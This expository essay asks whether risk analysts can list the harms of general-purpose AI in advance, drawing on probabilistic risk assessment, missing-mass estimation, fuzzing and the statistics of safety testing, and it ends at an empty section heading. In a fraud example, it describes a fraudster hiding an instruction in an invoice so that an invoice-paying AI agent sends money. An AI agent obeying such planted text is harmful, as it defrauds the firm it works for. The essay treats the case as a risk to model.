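# Can the Harms of General-Purpose AI Be Listed in Advance?

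## What a scenario list is and why general-purpose AI may leave it open

Risk analysis estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Its best-known quantitative method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century. Analysts list the ways a plant or vehicle could fail, estimate the risk from each and add up the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large application, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Researchers are now trying to apply the method to AI, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for risk modeling, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

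*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. In 2026, a single system can write software, answer expert questions in mathematics and science, produce images and, when connected to tools, work as an agent that takes actions over many steps. PRA was developed for machines with one job. Whether it can also cover general-purpose AI depends on what a list of harms has to contain and how much an analyst can safely leave out.

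### The three questions

The definition of risk behind most of this work comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a table. Each row holds a scenario, which is a described chain of events from a starting cause to a harm, together with its probability and its consequence. In symbols, risk is the set of triplets

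R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is the scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The NRC still uses these questions: the glossary entry NRC's *Probabilistic risk analysis* calls them the "risk triplet".

Each row in the table stands for a category of events. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. So a finite table can cover an unlimited number of possible events, provided that each event falls under some row.

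Many engineers use a simpler formula, in which risk is probability multiplied by consequence. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* presents this formula alongside the triplets. Kaplan and Garrick found the formula misleading because it gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. They preferred a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level.

### A fraud attempt, worked through

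Analysts usually fill in the rows with an event tree, which starts from an initiating event and branches forward wherever a safeguard can work or fail. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study.

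Suppose a fraudster asks a language model to write an email in the name of a firm's supplier, with an invoice for $50,000 and a new bank account number. The figures in this example are invented. Criminals use AI for scams and fraud, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common or serious the harm is.

Suppose the model refuses 40% of such requests, and the firm's mail filter stops 80% of the resulting emails. A clerk who receives one makes the payment in 10% of cases. The bank recalls one payment in four, which leaves the firm with $2,000 in costs. Otherwise the firm loses the full $50,000.

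| How the attempt ends | Calculation | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 0.4 | 0.400 | $0 | $0 |
| Filter stops the email | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.480 | $0 | $0 |
| Clerk does not pay | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.108 | $0 | $0 |
| Clerk pays, bank recalls the money | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.003 | $2,000 | $6 |
| Clerk pays, money is gone | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.009 | $50,000 | $450 |
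| All endings | | 1.000 | | $456 |

An attempt can end in only one of these ways, so the analyst can add the rows. The chance of some loss is 0.012, the chance of losing the full $50,000 is 0.009, and the average loss is $456 per attempt. A thousand attempts would lead to about nine full losses. Each probability depends on the branches before it. For example, the clerk's 10% applies only to emails that got past a filter, and these are probably more convincing than the ones it stopped.

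A complete risk model would have many such trees, perhaps including one for a phone call in the cloned voice of the firm's director. The analyst sums across them in the same way, taking care not to count any event twice.

Now suppose the firm also lets an AI agent read some of its invoices and pay those that look routine. A fraudster hides an instruction to the agent in the text of an invoice, and the agent sends the money without the clerk ever seeing the email. The tree has no branch for this outcome, so the total can be too low even if every figure in the table is right.

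### Completeness uncertainty

Engineers call this gap completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a risk model leaves out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes known omissions from unknown ones. Analysts may know that their model of a plant leaves out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, and they can often address such an omission with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that puts an upper limit on the risk it could add. They can't do this for unknown omissions, because nobody knows what to calculate, so the NRC's guidance relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

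When the method was new, critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the trouble lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that scenario lists have this limit, but not that it counted against building reactors, since any alternative would need its own risk analysis, which would be incomplete in the same way.

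They fixed this by adding one more row, labelled "other", for every scenario not yet on the list. The analyst estimates that row's probability from evidence, which always includes the fact that none of its scenarios has happened yet, since any that had would have its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the years without such an event into an estimate. How informative those years are depends on how many there are and how far the system has stayed the same. The developer of a general-purpose model may replace it within months, and its users keep changing what they do with it, so the record is short and much of it concerns a different system.

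Even after this repair, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Garrick blamed habit more than principle, saying that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but skip them because the regulations do not require them. That is a fair explanation for omissions analysts know about, but the dispute over AI is mostly about omissions they are unaware of.

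### Why the list might stay open

The argument that no scenario list can be complete for general-purpose AI has five premises. They are independent enough that a reader can accept some and reject others.

Nobody can test every input to a general-purpose AI system. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten fragments, and real prompts run to thousands. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper on policing, contrasts this with narrow AI, which had a limited range of inputs and a definition of a right answer fixed in advance. Researchers could therefore learn something about the same task elsewhere from studying a system in one setting. Open-ended text has no such fixed task. But the number of inputs proves little by itself. An adding machine also accepts more sums than anyone could check, and nobody worries about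 it, because one simple rule covers them all. The number of inputs matters only if they are hard to sort into categories that the system handles alike.

Users also find purposes that the developer did not foresee. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, called evaluating the risk of general models "intractable" because, without a stated operating envelope, they have too many applications and therefore too many risks. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. A risk assessment would then cover one intended use at a time, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general. The scenario list can be closed because it covers only that use. A hospital that buys a model for one task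 can limit the assessment this way, but doing so is much harder for the developer of a public chatbot, whose customers choose the task.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, reach a similar view by dividing risk into the source of harm, the people and things exposed to it, and how easily they are harmed. Open-ended use makes all three hard to estimate. Yet they grant that analysts can foresee many misuses. Once a model can write code, it is easy to predict that someone will trick it into writing malicious code, but analysts have no probability for that scenario before release. Some lists that look incomplete therefore do include the scenarios but lack their probabilities.

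Listing harms is also difficult because developers and customers combine models, tools and agents into larger systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system is able to do, and that evidence from one configuration may leave questions open about another. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Older methods that examine parts one by one miss failures that arise only in the system as a whole, and Khlaaf faults the AI field for borrowing them for this reason. Event trees are less vulnerable to this criticism because a tree can in principle contain several failures at once, but someone has to think of the combination first.

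A scenario list may also omit harms from capabilities that appear with scale. A reactor's designers choose its parts and know what each is for, whereas developers of AI models choose a training procedure that produces the model's abilities. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a machine-learning model fixes how it learns but not what it learns. A larger model may therefore have an ability that nobody predicted from smaller ones, and a scenario that relied on that ability would have looked impossible when the analysts drew up their list. The project page *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, which promotes a version of PRA for AI, lists unexpected jumps in capability among the reasons for a new method, but states that the method may still miss "unknown unknowns".

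The remaining premise is that an adaptive adversary, unlike a failing valve, investigates the options and chooses in response to the defences. A fraudster who finds that the filter catches emails, for example, will try the telephone or the agent that pays invoices. A path missing from the list, and therefore undefended, may then become more likely than the paths on it.

The conclusion drawn from these premises is that the unmodeled remainder, the total probability of harm through scenarios missing from the risk model, could exceed the total probability of harm through the scenarios analysts modeled. Jackson and colleagues make the related claim that failure modes can be specified and bounded in nuclear power and aerospace but not in the most advanced AI systems.

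### Incomplete, numerous or dominant

"The list is incomplete" can mean at least three things: that some scenarios are missing, that a great many are missing, or that the missing ones account for most of the risk. People who argue about completeness often switch between these claims, which require quite different evidence.

Every risk analysis omits something. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the committee that the NRC appointed to review the Reactor Safety Study wrote that completeness in the mathematical sense is impossible, and that what matters is reasonable assurance that the analysts have omitted only small contributions (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The committee counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

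Even a large number of missing scenarios does not show that an estimate is far off. A million missing scenarios with a probability of one in a trillion each add up to only one in a million. In the fraud example, by contrast, a single missing scenario could make the estimate much too low. If the invoice-paying agent loses the firm $50,000 in two of every hundred attempts, the unmodeled remainder for a loss of that size is 0.02 and the modeled total is 0.009. The true figure is then 0.029, more than three times what the analyst reported.

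A numeric estimate fails only if the omitted scenarios carry most of the risk. That is also the committee's threshold, since the true risk is then more than double the stated one. The premises about endless inputs, unforeseen uses and new combinations make it likely that many scenarios are missing, but they give no reason to think that the missing ones are especially probable or severe. The premises about unpredicted capabilities and adversaries do, because a new ability may open the way to a worse kind of harm, and attackers target whatever the defenders overlooked.

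Even for reactors, it was hard to settle whether the list of accident sequences was complete. Lewis and colleagues noted that in the three years after the study, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled the estimated risk. Some members of the group took this, together with several hundred reactor-years of operating experience, as a sign that unidentified sequences would raise the estimate by a small multiple at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

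A nuclear reactor has one main hazard, a known inventory of radioactive material. Analysts can therefore sort an enormous number of accident sequences by how much each contributes to the risk of a core melt, which could release that material. The harms of a general-purpose AI system have no single source like this, because the same system can draft fraudulent invoices for one user and review medical notes for another.

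The opposing argument is that every path to a severe harm must pass through a few necessary capabilities or resources, so an analyst can bound the harm's probability without listing the paths. If so, the reactor's advantage would extend to severe harms from general-purpose AI. In the fraud example, the money has to leave the firm's bank account however the fraudster deceives the firm. A bank that refuses any transfer above $5,000 to a new payee therefore limits the loss from each transfer, even if the fraudster uses a deception nobody thought of. The limit doesn't protect the firm if the fraudster wants its customer records instead.

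## The arithmetic of an incomplete scenario list

Anyone who relies on a calculated risk also has to allow for a mistake in the calculation, and for very small risks the mistake can matter more than the figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic. Let X be the event that a catastrophe happens, and A the event that the argument for the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

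P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means "not A". Scientists who publish a risk estimate supply only P(X|A). The reader has to judge the other terms.

Suppose the published estimate is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks catastrophe unlikely, and again says one in a thousand. Then

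P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

### Applying the formula to a list

For a scenario list, A can mean that the list has no serious omission. The listed scenarios can still happen if the analyst has missed others, so an omission adds to the listed risk. For small probabilities, the total is roughly

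listed risk + (chance of a serious omission × risk from the omitted scenarios if there is one)

The product in brackets estimates the unmodeled remainder. Suppose, using invented figures, that the listed risk is one in a million, the chance of a serious omission is 10%, and the omitted scenarios, if there are any, carry a risk of one in a thousand. The remainder is then one in 10,000, which is 100 times the listed risk. In the table, the remainder stays the same and the listed risk varies.

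| Listed risk | Remainder | Total | Remainder's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01% | 0.0101% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.2% |

If the listed risk is 5%, the same omission hardly matters. Ord and colleagues similarly say that such a correction might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. Incompleteness is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that a system is very safe than to the claim that it is dangerous. A developer who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million has to defend the completeness of the list, but an estimate of 5% is already reason to act even if the list is incomplete.

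Nobody has measured the risk given an omission, which is the weak point of the calculation. If that risk were one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, the remainder in the first row would be a hundredth of the listed risk. Under the formula, a remainder can be much larger than a small estimate, but judging whether it is in a particular case requires evidence about what the analysts may have missed.

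### How often careful analyses go wrong

There is some evidence on the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

Longer arguments have more places for a mistake. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator near New York, put the risk of a disaster from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the published limit.

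These figures cover errors of every kind, most of which don't involve overlooking a catastrophe. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is closer to an omitted scenario. The designers expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers made the error in their model even though they knew the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high.

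Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A physicist who worked on its safety case spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson, a legal scholar, replies that the chance of an error in the assessment might be one in ten or one in a hundred, and that this chance largely determines the upper bound on the risk. That bound is very high because it assumes disaster is certain if the assessment is flawed. Johnson grants that an error would not make the collider dangerous. A usable estimate still needs the last step in Ord and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the chance of error by the risk of disaster if the assessment is wrong.

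### Could the uncertainty lower the estimate?

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument may overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But they correct an estimate of one in a billion upwards because, if the argument behind it fails, practically any other value will be higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%.

Adding a missing scenario can only raise the estimated total, but analysts also forget safeguards, which makes their estimates too high. In the earlier fraud example, an analyst who overlooked the bank's power to recall payments would have put the average loss at $600 per attempt instead of $456. Correcting other flaws in an analysis can also lower the risk figure. The New York collider had run for five years before two researchers found that its safety analysis had relied too much on the Earth's survival so far, even though anyone able to ask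 about the risk must live on a planet that survived. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world. If every such possibility counted, the argument would seem to rule out every action. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two expected losses cancel.

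Physicists made a similar joke about the LHC, saying that quantum mechanics gave it a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man. The critics' specific worry was that some current theories allowed the collider to make black holes. It is reasonable to expect something similarly specific from someone who claims a large remainder for AI. They need some account of how the system could do serious harm, such as an ability it has or the access its users give it, even if they can't describe the whole chain of events.

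Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, considers the related worry that avoiding every tiny chance of an enormous disaster would rule out almost anything, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer, but it makes a complete list less important. If the scenarios already on the list carry a risk of several percent, the missing ones would have to be very dangerous to change the decision.

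Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take published estimates at face value. The estimate in the opening example would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the published figure.

### Independent arguments

A new safety argument can't remove the remainder, because it may be flawed too, but it can make the remainder much smaller if its flaws are independent of those in the old one. Suppose two arguments are each sufficient to show safety, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when the arguments fail, adding the second argument reduces the remainder from one in a million to one in a billion.

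If both arguments depend on the same assumption, and it has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least that high. The second argument then reduces the risk that remains after the first by at most a factor of ten, instead of a thousand.

Ord and colleagues cite the 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the LHC as a good example of layered arguments, where each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

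It is less clear whether the arguments were independent. Johnson points out that physicists with ties to CERN did the main safety work, and that the case had changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN then relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, until a prominent physicist questioned that theory in 2004. Scenario lists have the same problem. If two teams each have a 10% chance of missing a particular scenario, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. But teams with the same training are likely to miss the same scenarios, so the real chance is probably higher.

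### Many omissions with little weight

So far the remainder has been a single guessed number. It depends on how probability is spread over the scenarios, and it can be very small even when the set of scenarios is open-ended.

Suppose the likeliest scenario has a probability of one in 1,000, the next one in 2,000, the next one in 4,000, and so on without end. Suppose also that no two can happen together. The infinite series adds up to only two in 1,000:

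1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + … = 2/1,000

Wherever the analyst stops, the omitted scenarios together have the same probability as the last one on the list. After ten scenarios, the infinitely many that remain have a combined probability of one in 512,000, less than 0.1% of the total.

A slower decline gives a very different result. Imagine a million scenarios with weights proportional to 1/rank, so that the second is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and the hundredth a hundredth as likely. The share held by the top 100 is

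(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 5.19 ÷ 14.39 ≈ 36%

The other 64% lies in scenarios that are each less than a hundredth as likely as the first. A list of 1,000 scenarios would cover 52%, and covering 90% would take about 237,000. In this case, the analyst could list every scenario that looks important on its own and still miss most of the risk. Broad categories help only if they cover the many unlikely scenarios as well as the familiar ones.

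Ecologists distinguish a habitat's richness, which is the number of species, from its evenness, which is how equally the individuals are divided among them. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, illustrates evenness with a program that has two execution paths. The inputs might divide equally between the paths, or 90% might take one of them. The richness is the same in both cases. The premises about endless inputs and unforeseen uses of AI concern only richness.

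### Estimating the chance of something unseen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the weight of the unseen kinds without knowing what they are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, pose the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After drawing some balls and putting each one back, what is the chance that the next has a colour not yet seen? The Good-Turing estimate is

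number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 randomly chosen reports of harm from an AI system and sorts them into kinds. If 30 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 30/1,000, or 3%.

This works because 30 of the 1,000 reports are each the only one of their kind. Those 30, or 3%, would have been new to someone who had read all the others, and the next report should be new about as often. The common kinds affect the estimate only by adding to the total number of reports.

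The estimate has a small upward bias of at most 2/(n+1) for n observations, or about 0.2 percentage points here. Random error matters more. Böhme cites a proof that the average squared error is below 1/n. For 1,000 reports, this puts the typical error below about three percentage points. That limit is as large as the estimate itself, though the error is often smaller. For a million reports, the limit is 0.1 points.

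When the stakes are high, estimates of the remainder must be accurate relative to its size, since confusing one in a million with one in 10,000 could be disastrous. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* proves that no method can guarantee arbitrarily good relative accuracy for every distribution of kinds, even as the sample grows. The proof shows only that relative errors above 0.01% will sometimes occur, so it does not establish that estimates are poor in practice.

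### The method in software testing

Böhme applied these estimates to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records any crashes. The "species" are the program's execution paths. In one trial, a fuzzer tested a widely used image-reading library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to eight in ten million.

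The tool had found no crashes. Any input that caused one would count as a new path, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal a crash. The limit was cautious because most new paths are harmless. Böhme estimated that 22% of the paths within the tool's reach were still undiscovered at the 12-hour point, but together they accounted for only about seven inputs in a million.

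Such a figure has two limitations for a risk analyst. It gives the chance of a new behaviour on a single input, so at a rate of eight in ten million, a service that receives 100 million requests a day could expect about 80 new behaviours on the first day. It also doesn't measure how much harm a new behaviour will do.

The count can also mislead when several new kinds appear at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program in which the hundredth test run reaches a long stretch of unexplored code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was one-fifth that of the ordinary estimate. When one report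 contains several new kinds of harm, an analyst of AI incidents could make the same correction by counting reports instead of kinds.

### Unrepresentative samples and a changing world

The method assumes that the analyst draws every observation independently from the population of interest. A survey of the world's rainforests that skipped Madagascar would miss the many species found only there, and nothing in the sample would reveal the gap. Böhme compares this with a program that runs most of its code only when a file begins with the right identifying number. If the fuzzer never produces that number, the estimate covers only the small part of the program that runs without it. Reports of AI harm have similar gaps, since victims may not notice a fraud and firms may not disclose one.

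*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine-learning systems by also counting conditions that appear in the data too rarely to support reliable predictions. This is more useful to an engineer than counting only unseen conditions, but the sample must still resemble the system's actual use.

A different error arises when the testing tool changes as it runs. Many fuzzers keep any input that reached new code and try variations on it, so they get better at finding new paths over time. In Böhme's trial on the image library, the tool had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for fifteen minutes was 71.7%, but the tool reached 83.3%. Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries slowed. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially"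 understate the risk for such tools. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing even though reaching the intended level of safety would take orders of magnitude longer. The figure of eight in ten million came from a tool of this kind, so it may be too low.

The bias arises even though the program under test stays the same and only the search improves. A general-purpose AI system also changes. If the analyst's 1,000 reports all date from before an AI agent could make payments, the 3% estimate leaves out any new kinds of harm made possible by that ability.

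## What testing can show when inputs cannot be listed

Incident reports reach a developer only after someone has been harmed. Before release, the developer can look for failures by running the system on test inputs, but these can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs the system could receive.

### Counting the inputs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt has 10⁵ possibilities, so the number of different prompts of 1,000 tokens is

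(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Nearly all possible 1,000-token prompts are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible prompts, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

In a conversation, the model receives the earlier messages along with the newest one, so a long exchange can produce a single input of 10,000 tokens or more. Inputs can also include images. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about 10 to the power 362,500 possible images of that size.

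The same input can also produce different answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. One acceptable answer therefore doesn't show that the model will always respond acceptably, even to the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. For one of the four, only about half the responses went wrong, so a tester who took a single response could easily have missed the problem.

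### Why the count proves little

A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen people gets about the same margin of error in a country of 5 million as in one of 300 million. Similarly, if a fraction p of queries leads to a failure and a tester draws n queries at random, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, regardless of how many queries are possible.

Software testers also sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups that a system handles alike, and try a few values from each. For language models, the boundaries between these classes are hard to identify in advance. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated questions from templates by varying details such as names, drinks, places and numbers. Failures were spread fairly evenly over the names, drinks and places, but clustered at a few values of some of the numbers. A tester who assumed the numbers were interchangeable and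 tried two or three would probably have missed the values where failures clustered.

### The rule of three

Suppose n tests produce no failures. To find out how high the failure rate could still be, statisticians usually rule out any rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

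p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

If a developer runs a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million. For a service that receives a billion queries a day, that result is compatible with anything from zero to 3,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn failure rates into expected incidents. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure, because the total depends on whether only harmful answers count or also, for instance, every answer to a request the model should have refused.

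Publicly available safety benchmarks contain far fewer than a million prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur calculates that a run with no harmful answers on AdvBench puts an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate of harmful answers. A model that answered one such prompt in 1,000 harmfully would have a 59% chance of completing the benchmark without a harmful answer.

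Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that benchmarks are close to worthless. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers, and a test of 520 prompts produces none. If the old rate was 1%, this result is about 14 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one, which is strong evidence for the claim. If the old rate was 0.1%, the result is only 1.3 times as likely. Benchmarks of this size can therefore support claims about common failures but provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

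The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Benchmark writers often phrase one request in many ways, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 versions of the same request, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction reduces them to the equivalent of about 150 independent prompts.

Readers of safety reports often can't apply the rule. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean that no failures occurred if the developer states neither the number of trials nor how it rounded. A tester who does record failures can also use Good-Turing methods to estimate the chance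 of an unseen kind of failure, which *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries out on coding sessions.

### Matching the tests to real use

The limit of 3/n applies only to the population of queries that the tester sampled. Engineers call the mix of inputs in real use the operational profile. Littlewood (2000) stresses in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and no statistical technique can use test results from one environment to predict reliability in a different one.

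Suppose that 1% of real queries are in a language missing from the developer's million tests, and that the model fails on one in 1,000 of those queries. These failures alone would amount to ten per million queries overall, or 10,000 a day at a billion queries a day, although the tests seemed to limit the daily total to 3,000.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real queries. Most harmful requests should differ from ordinary ones, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks despite the low score. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Attackers also depart from the operational profile on purpose.

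A developer that already runs a chatbot can draw tests from its logs. Those logs are probably the best available guide to how people will use the next model, but like old incident reports, they leave out anything the model's new abilities make possible.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

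Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment on a small program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

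The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Testers also cannot confirm independence for very reliable software. If shared failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none. A developer who uses one language model to check another should also worry about shared failures, particularly if both models learned from similar text.

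Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Their argument, which Littlewood summarizes, is that after t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no other evidence can claim only a 50:50 chance of another t₀ hours without one. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t = t₀. By this formula, reducing the chance of failure in the next hour to one in a billion takes about a billion clean hours.

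Testing can show that a system meets more modest targets. The computerized protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has to work when the reactor needs shutting down, and the original requirement allowed it to fail on one demand in 10,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that size. Showing a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600. Before the station opened, the experts reviewing all the evidence had accepted only the weaker figure of one in 1,000, which turned out to be enough for the plant as a whole.

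Fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. Littlewood cites IBM data on large software products in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixes can also introduce new faults, so a cautious assessor counts only the tests passed since the last change. A developer who retrains a language model would then have to restart the count.

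Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a query takes seconds. Showing that a service with a billion queries a day has at most one failure a day takes three billion tests without a failure, or three days of traffic. A large developer might manage that if a program could grade the answers. For a failure that must not happen more than once in ten years, the same calculation requires 30 years of traffic. Direct testing can therefore support claims about everyday failures, but not about a catastrophe that should never happen, unless there is a way to extrapolate from more common failures to rare ones.

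### Choosing tests instead of sampling them

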